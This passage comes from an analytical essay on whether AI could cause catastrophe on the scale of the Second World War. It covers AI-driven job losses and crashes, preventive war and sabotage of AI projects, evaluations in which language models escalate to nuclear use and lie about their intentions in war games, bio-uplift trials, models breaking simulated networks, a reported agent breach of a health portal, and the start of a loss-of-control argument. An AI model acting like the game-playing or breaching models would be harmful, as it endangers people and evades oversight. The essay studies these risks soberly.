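A fall in wages therefore need not bankrupt a rich state with a large AI industry. But the people who gained from AI might block higher taxes, or parliament might act too slowly. Poorer countries might have no comparable source of revenue.

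### Unemployment, austerity and the Nazi vote

Germany is the main example of an economic crisis helping to destroy a democracy and leading to a world war. The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928, before the Depression, and 37 per cent in July 1932, when about 30 per cent of German workers were unemployed. But *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen, Tanner and Wagner, 2008) found that the unemployed turned disproportionately to the Communists. The Nazis gained more from people such as shopkeepers, small farmers and domestic workers, who had become poorer but were in less danger of losing their jobs.

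Chancellor Heinrich Brüning made matters worse between 1930 and 1932 by cutting spending and raising taxes in the middle of the slump, largely through emergency decrees. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner, McKee and Stuckler, 2021) used results from about a thousand districts in four elections and found that those that suffered more from austerity gave the Nazis a larger share of the vote. The pattern also held between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. This suggests that two countries with equally high unemployment could have different politics if only one protected people's incomes.

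Bank failures also helped the Nazis, but their effect depended on existing prejudice. Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, collapsed in July 1931. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth traced which firms and cities had depended on it. They found that incomes fell further in those cities and support for the Nazis rose more. Danatbank had a Jewish chairman, whom Nazi propaganda blamed for the crisis. The increase in Nazi support was greater in cities with a history of antisemitism.

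Most countries that suffered in the Depression did not become dictatorships. American unemployment came close to Germany's, but American voters replaced Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in an ordinary election. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries and found that long depressions helped far-right parties most where democracy was new, where such parties already had seats in parliament, and where electoral rules made seats easy to win. Countries that had lost the First World War were also more vulnerable.

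Even in Germany, Hitler needed more than votes to take power. His party lost two million votes in the November 1932 election and was left with only a third of the vote. Conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg that they could control Hitler, and Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933. Hitler then needed emergency powers and violence against his opponents to build a dictatorship, and several years of rearmament before he could start a world war.

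Conditions would vary widely between countries in a jobs crisis caused by AI. Most rich democracies have been democratic for much longer than Germany had in 1930 and have more generous welfare systems, which makes a repeat of what happened there less likely. But governments have never had to deal with unemployment that kept rising while the economy grew, so the 1930s are an imperfect guide to how voters would react.

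### If AI disappoints

Investors could lose a great deal of money if AI proved less useful than they expect, or if it worked well but competition kept prices too low to repay the cost of building it. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more cable than customers would pay to use. Many of the companies went bankrupt, but people kept using the cables.

An end to the boom would directly reduce spending on construction and equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is a little over 2 per cent of American output, although some of the money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. American housing investment fell by about 4 per cent of output between its 2005–06 peak and 2010. In the Depression, all private investment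 fell from about 16 per cent of output in 1929 to 3 per cent in 1932. Even if AI spending stopped completely, the direct loss would be much smaller than in the Depression.

Shareholders could lose much more. Gita Gopinath, formerly the International Monetary Fund's second most senior official, estimated in *The Economist* in 2025 that a crash as steep as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. The table compares the American loss with losses in earlier crashes.

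| Crash | Wealth lost, as a share of a year's American output | Peak unemployment | What happened to American banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–32 | About 70% (listed shares) | 25% | About 9,000 failed |
| 2000–02 | About 50% (companies on the Nasdaq exchange) | 6.3% | Few failed |
| 2007–09 | About 75% (all household wealth) | 10% | More than 300 failed by the end of 2010, and the government rescued the largest |
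| AI crash in Gopinath's estimate | About 70% (household wealth) | Unknown | Unknown |

The figures cover different kinds of wealth, so the comparison is rough. Still, losses of similar size led to very different levels of unemployment, which suggests that the severity of a slump depends on more than the size of the paper losses. It matters a great deal whether the losses cause banks to fail, because firms that never owned the falling assets can then lose their deposits and credit. In 2008 banks had used short-term borrowing to buy securities backed by mortgages, so a fall in house prices threatened to make the banks insolvent. Dot-com shareholders had borrowed much less, and their losses caused only a mild recession.

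At first the AI boom looked more like the dot-com boom, because large technology companies paid for most of it out of profits. Debt has since become more important. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected companies to spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028 and to raise about half of it from outside, including some $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend money but are not banks. Americans owed far more on their homes in 2008, over $10 trillion. But Morgan Stanley made its estimate before spending rose sharply in 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell how much banks have lent to the funds.

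Governments could also respond better than they did after 1929, when the Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail and the gold standard forced many countries to keep interest rates high. In December 2026 investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate to about 4.1 per cent, the Los Angeles Times reports. That would leave room for large cuts after a crash, but the Fed might be slower to make them than in 2008 because inflation is already above its target.

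A crash could still affect politics for years. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After financial crises, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent would rise to 13. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. A three-point gain is enough to change which parties can form a government, but it is far less than the Nazis gained.

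Mass job losses and a financial crash could also happen together. AI companies might go bankrupt while their models continued to replace workers, much as the telecoms cables stayed in use after the companies that laid them failed. Governments would then have to support the unemployed and rescue lenders at the same time.

### How far either case gets on the yardstick

Neither job losses nor a financial crash would come close to the war in direct deaths. The economic collapse that followed the end of communism in Europe and Central Asia was one of the worst peacetime collapses in modern history. UNICEF estimated that it led to more than three million excess deaths during the 1990s, less than a twentieth of the 70 million at the lower threshold.

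The fall in living standards could come closer to the war's. American consumer spending per person dropped by about 21 per cent in the Depression, compared with an average of 34 per cent in the 23 countries the war hit hardest. An AI crash would probably do much less damage than the Depression unless it spread to the banks and governments failed to stop it. Mass job losses could cost workers more than a third of their income, but only if wages collapsed as in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios and governments did not redistribute the gains from AI.

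Rapid automation could be as transformative as the war if it reorganised a large economy as quickly as American mobilisation did. It would also weaken the bargaining power of ordinary citizens, who could no longer threaten to withhold their labour. A financial crash would slow this transformation, at least for a time.

Either case could lead to much greater destruction by bringing an aggressive government to power or by breaking up world trade, as the Depression did. But many further steps would have to follow, as they did in Germany. Job losses or a financial crash therefore look much more likely to cause a severe depression or a lasting redistribution of income than tens of millions of deaths.

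## Could AI cause a war between great powers?

A war between great powers could kill tens of millions of people far more directly than a depression could. A state might attack a rival that was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. AI might also make a nuclear first strike look feasible, or mislead leaders in a crisis. Each of these routes raises the older question of why states ever fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

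### Why states fight when both would lose

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 0.4 from war, so both would gain from any division that gives each side more than 0.4. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) what could stop sensible leaders from agreeing on such a division, and found two convincing answers.

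War can break out because leaders know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and have good reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians badly underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not easily correct them, because Russia would have dismissed a boast, and detailed proof would have given away Japan's plans. Advanced AI could create the same difficulty. A government that had used AI to find weaknesses in its rival's computer networks could not prove that it had done so without helping the rival repair them.

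The other answer is the commitment problem. A state that will soon be much stronger may promise not to exploit its strength, but no court can hold it to the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

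Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger. He also argued that a lack of information is a poor explanation for some wars. For example, British leaders became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as they became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

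### A rival about to gain decisive AI

Suppose a declining state and a rising state compete for a prize, such as control of a region, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war today would keep the prize for both periods, so victory is worth 2. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today, and war would reduce its payoff by 0.2. Its expected payoff from attacking is therefore 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

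If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will have advanced AI and will concede only what the declining state could expect to gain by fighting then.

| Chance of winning tomorrow | Value of war tomorrow, at a cost of 0.1 | Most that peace can yield | Value of attacking today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Keep the peace |
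| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Attack |

In the last case, the rival would be willing to promise the declining state a larger share later to avoid a war now, but that state has no reason to believe it.

The example assumes that both sides see the shift coming and that an attack would prevent it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Suppose the declining state thinks the rival's project has an even chance of failing, and that if it fails, its own chance of winning would stay at 0.7. Tomorrow would then be worth 0.3 on average, and peace could yield 1.3, so it would not attack. With these numbers, it would attack only if it were more than two-thirds sure that the shift was coming. Destroying data centres might also only delay the shift, because the researchers would still know how to build the system.

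But the motive for war becomes much stronger if the shift is permanent. With ten periods instead of two, attacking today would be worth 7 minus the losses from the war, while peace would be worth at most 1.8. The declining state would attack even if its losses were five times what the prize is worth in one period. Nuclear retaliation would cause far greater losses than that, which is the main reason to doubt that one nuclear power would openly attack another to stop its AI.

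Leaders could also start a war if they wrongly believe that an uncertain shift in power is sure to happen. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of doubt about what rivals have built is the main danger, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and states to neglect safety. Openness would reduce the risk of a war over a false alarm, but if a rival really were about to gain decisive power, it would only confirm leaders' fears.

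### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project could try sabotage before resorting to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could develop weapons that no rival could resist. A state might instead lose control of the AI, which would endanger its rivals too. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have less reason to attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual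 assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attack in the Cold War.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developers' messages, and hackers or insiders could then secretly damage the model or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling would come next, followed by missile strikes, and then by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that states could protect their projects. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

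To reduce the risk of war, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular projects, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. If this worked, it would prevent the sudden shift in power that creates the motive for attack in the worked example.

Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a state's AI project would deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state gains little by giving in, because stopping its own project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They replied that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If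 it also refused to negotiate, they argued, it would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay a project, but it doesn't address the critics' fear of "stronger measures" against a nuclear power.

A second dispute is about when a state should act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursive self-improvement as the line for AI. They add that a vague threat can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response. David Abecassis warns that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that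 most projections estimate it would take months or years.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has crossed this line. METR could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, even with the company's help. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less, so its government might attack too early or wait too long.

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney also questioned whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. That could happen only if the feedback loop became strong enough to keep accelerating, and the available estimates don't settle whether it would.

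Better computer security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. But they also want AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and thieves, and much of that security would also keep out saboteurs.

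Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous, but they blame the race rather than their proposal. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend making the United States better able to withstand what its rivals might do with AI. A country that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack first.

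### Could AI find or disable nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it to be used in retaliation. Nuclear powers therefore hide some on submarines, and several also use mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help locate both the submarines and the launchers, or help build a missile defence that could stop the few weapons that survived an attack.

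A first strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the attacker would have little more than a one-in-three chance of destroying them all. This calculation assumes that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others. A cyberattack that disabled the command system could stop all the launchers from firing, so it might be a greater threat than better tracking.

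Fearon doubts that AI would make either kind of attack reliable. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that no state could test such an operation under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. He concludes that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His argument is persuasive for large arsenals, but less so for a country such as North Korea, which has fewer weapons and fewer ways to hide them.

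There is some evidence that AI is making military forces easier to track. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm claimed to have located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by combining large amounts of ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications. Surface ships are also much easier to find than submarines, so the claim is little evidence that AI can track submarines, the most important part of the American nuclear force.

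Leaders' fear of a first strike could cause a war even if the strike would fail. According to Fearon's 1995 article, two states that could each attack first can reach a lasting bargain only if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by less than the combined costs of war to both sides, measured as shares of the prize. If the advantage is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.4, they can keep the peace. If new weapons reduce the costs to 0.2, one side will do better by attacking, whatever the bargain.

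Nuclear war would normally be so destructive that this condition is easy to meet. Fearon also thought the advantage of striking first had seldom caused wars by itself, even in 1914, but could make other disputes harder to settle. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might keep them ready to launch within minutes or let junior commanders fire them. Either choice would make a first strike against it less likely to succeed, but would also increase the risk of an accidental launch.

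### Bad advice and false alarms

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). AI could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence, predicting what an enemy will do and drafting options for leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models behaved when they played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's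 choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

| Model | Used at least tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 7 per cent is a single case. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

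No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them but in only 17 per cent of the others. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which may have encouraged the models to escalate when real leaders would accept a stalemate.

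Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test with simpler questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises and the rest decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country made the decision and added sentences to some scenarios to increase the pressure. This produced 9,514 questions, which they put to each of eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

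In the crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Two of the five options were nuclear, so choosing at random would have given 40 per cent. Most of the nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions.

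Nuclear use was much more common in Payne's games, partly because each game involved many decisions. A model that used nuclear weapons in 1.9 per cent of separate decisions would use them at least once in about a quarter of 16-turn games. Much of the remaining difference may be due to the contest between players, the deadlines or the rules for winning.

Neither experiment shows what a government would do. No human colleagues challenged the models' choices, no real country was at risk, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Jensen and colleagues' questions had no correct answers, and the fixed options left out choices such as waiting for more information. But the inconsistent answers are still worrying, because an official who asks a model only once may take its recommendation for a considered judgement when a second attempt would have produced a different one.

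Dangerous mistakes happen without AI too. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI might catch such errors by comparing more sources, or it might make a false alarm convincing enough for an officer to believe. The risk would be greatest if leaders had only minutes to decide.

AI agents could also cause a crisis without any government's involvement. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports both the attack on Hugging Face and Australia's claim that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Suppose an American company's agent shut down a Chinese power grid during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might believe Washington had ordered the attack and retaliate. Such a misunderstanding is a more plausible cause of the superpower cyberwar Ferguson imagined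 than a model trying to start one.

### The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have tried to reduce this risk for several years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American limits on chip exports. But that November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

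In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) said the next exchange would be in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue was established but the channel was still being set up. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place.

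The channel could be useful if an AI agent attacked the wrong target, because the government concerned could quickly explain what had happened. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed by VOA, said that each country would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. The other government would also have to believe the explanation, and it might not, because a government that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to call it an accident.

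A hotline helps much less with the commitment problem, because neither country could use it to prove that it would not exploit a future lead. Proving that would require inspections of data centres or limits that each side could check. In the Kreps collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that such checks are hard because civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies adopt standards that make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. The September agreement includes no such measures.

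### How large would such a war be?

Most sabotage of AI projects would probably not cause a war. Governments already hack one another's computers without going to war, and secret damage to a training run might never become public. Missile strikes on data centres would be far more dangerous. They might kill few people at first, especially at remote sites, but a nuclear power could not easily ignore an attack on its territory.

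Even a large conventional war could kill far fewer people than the Second World War. In the Korean War, American and Chinese armies fought each other directly, and two to three million people died. A war over AI would have to kill more than twenty times as many to reach the 70 million threshold. Fighting over Taiwan could do enormous economic damage by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, but the death toll would probably be closer to that of the Korean War than that of the Second World War unless the fighting lasted for years or became nuclear.

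A nuclear war could pass both thresholds within days. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed up to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. About 500 explosions that deadly would kill 70 million people, and about 1,800 would kill 250 million. The nuclear powers have roughly 12,000 warheads, many of them several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Smoke from burning cities could also damage harvests and cause a famine that killed many more people, though researchers disagree about how severe it would be.

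A failed first strike is the route most likely to reach the scale of the Second World War if it happens, because the attacker would aim at its rival's whole nuclear force and the survivors would have little reason to hold back. However, a government would have to take an almost suicidal gamble to attempt one. A mistake in a crisis seems more likely to start a war, since it doesn't require a decisive lead in AI, but leaders would have more chances to stop before using nuclear weapons. A preventive attack depends on leaders believing that a rival's AI will soon leave them defenceless, so the danger will grow if that belief becomes more reasonable.

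A state might also accept its rival's lead rather than fight. If China or the United States gave way, its rival could rewrite trade rules and alliances and decide who controls disputed territory. World politics could then change as much as it did after 1945, without a war.

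## Could AI-aided attacks or uncontrolled AI systems kill as many people as the war did?

AI could also contribute to mass killing without a war between states. A small group might use it to start an epidemic, or to shut down the systems that supply power, water and food. AI systems might also act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. To match the war, any of these would have to kill 70 million people (a little under 1 per cent of humanity) or, by the higher threshold, 250 million (3 per cent). The deadliest terrorist attack so far, on 11 September 2001, killed almost 3,000 people. Reaching the lower threshold would take more than 23,000 attacks like it.

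### Biological attack

Among biological weapons, only a contagious disease could plausibly kill tens of millions of people. Most weapons kill only the people they reach, so an attacker who wants to kill twice as many people needs roughly twice as much material. Anthrax, for example, does not normally spread from person to person, and letters containing it killed five people in the United States in 2001. But people who catch a contagious disease pass it on, so the death toll does not depend on how much the attacker can make.

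A pandemic would have to be far worse than COVID-19, which killed 15 to 25 million people, to match the war's toll of about 70 million. If 1 per cent of infected people died, 70 million deaths would require 7 billion infections, or most of humanity. At 5 per cent, it would take 1.4 billion. The influenza of 1918–20 shows that a natural disease can kill a share of the world's population comparable to the share killed in the war. But people avoid one another when a disease is killing many of those around them, and companies developed vaccines against COVID-19 in less than a year.

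An attacker also needs much more than knowledge. They have to obtain equipment and materials without arousing suspicion, acquire practical skill, test the weapon, and avoid falling ill. A group has to keep its members loyal and silent for months or years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to use biological weapons. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Few groups want to start an epidemic, because it would kill their own supporters too.

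The worry is that AI could make the necessary skills much more common. Suppose that 30,000 people had them and that one person in a million wanted to kill indiscriminately. Probably nobody would be in both groups, since the expected number is 0.03. If AI gave those skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30. These figures are invented, but they show why the ability of novices matters so much.

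#### A laboratory test with novices

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

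Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

There were some signs that AI helped a little. On one of the simpler tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining their results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without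 it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The same models had beaten experts on written biology tests. Many of the difficulties in the laboratory were practical ones that such tests leave out, and the models often got details wrong in ways that a novice could not recognise.

The models were up to date when the trial began, but all three companies had released newer ones by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. This delay is hard to avoid, because laboratory trials take months to run and assess, and companies release new models every few months. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

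More recently, in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift claim is consistent with the trial, since a trained team can spot a model's mistakes and already has the practical skills that the novices lacked.

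The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about skilled groups than about lone beginners. There are far fewer skilled groups, and most belong to states, which would have to expect the disease to reach their own people. Safeguards work only on models that companies control, because users can remove them from models that anyone can download. The danger depends partly on how soon downloadable models catch up with Mythos 5.

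### Breaking into networks

Judging by the biology trial, AI has advanced much further in hacking than in laboratory work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "ranges", simulated networks where an attack does no real damage. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

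AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

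In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken it in every run they completed, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A typical run took about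 15 hours and cost $168, so an attacker could afford to try many networks.

Real networks would be harder to attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that Zero Energy had no human defenders, that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's normal protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models an unintended head start. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or a human partner could improve the models' results.

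Attackers are already using AI against governments. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack.

### From disabled systems to deaths

A break-in to a computer network starts to kill people when the failure it causes lasts longer than their reserves, such as the fuel for a hospital's generator or the clean water in a house. Past failures give some idea of how many people might die.

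| Failure | How bad it was | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | None known |
| WannaCry, a computer worm, 2017 | Disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts for around a week | Researchers found no significant increase |
| Blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, 2003 | About 50 million people without power, mostly for less than two days | About 90 in New York City |
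| Texas power failure during a winter storm, 2021 | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, some for days | 246 in the official count for the whole storm |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | The average household without power for 84 days | About 3,000 |

The number of deaths from a blackout depends far more on how long it lasts than on how many people lose power. Most people in the 2003 blackout had power again before their supplies ran out. In Puerto Rico the outage lasted for months, and many people died because they could not get medical care or run equipment at home.

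Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico among about 3.3 million people, or 0.09 per cent. The same rate worldwide would mean about 7.5 million deaths, roughly a ninth of the lower threshold. That figure is too high for a cyberattack because it includes people killed by the storm itself. But Puerto Rico received food, generators and repair crews from elsewhere, and nobody could send them if every country lost power at once.

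Failures of food and water supply have also been limited so far. A cyberattack in 2021 closed the American beef plants of JBS, the world's largest meat company, but they reopened within days. When Milwaukee's water treatment failed in 1993, contaminated water made about 400,000 people ill and killed fewer than a hundred.

Much longer breakdowns are far deadlier. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war in Yemen had killed 377,000 people by the end of 2021, nearly 60 per cent of them through indirect causes such as hunger, unsafe water and lack of health care. Those indirect deaths amounted to about 0.75 per cent of Yemen's population over seven years. The same share of the world's population would be a little over 60 million people, close to the lower threshold.

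To reach that scale, a cyberattack would therefore have to leave most of the world in a condition like Yemen's for years. Fighting and restrictions on imports prevented recovery in Yemen, but cyberattackers would have to keep breaking systems faster than engineers everywhere could repair them. Engineers can also operate some equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian grid's operators did in 2015. The damage would last longer if an attack physically destroyed equipment, because large electrical transformers can take a year or more to replace, but the attack would still have to succeed in many countries with different systems.

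A cyberattack alone could thus kill thousands, and perhaps millions in an extreme case, but it seems unlikely to kill tens of millions. It is more dangerous when combined with something else, such as an epidemic that has already overstretched hospitals, or a crisis that it escalates into nuclear war.

### The argument that people could lose control

The attackers described so far are people using AI as a tool. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. The argument that this could kill people on the war's scale has four premises:

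- Companies will build AI systems that are at least as capable as skilled people.
- Some of these systems will have goals that their makers did not intend.
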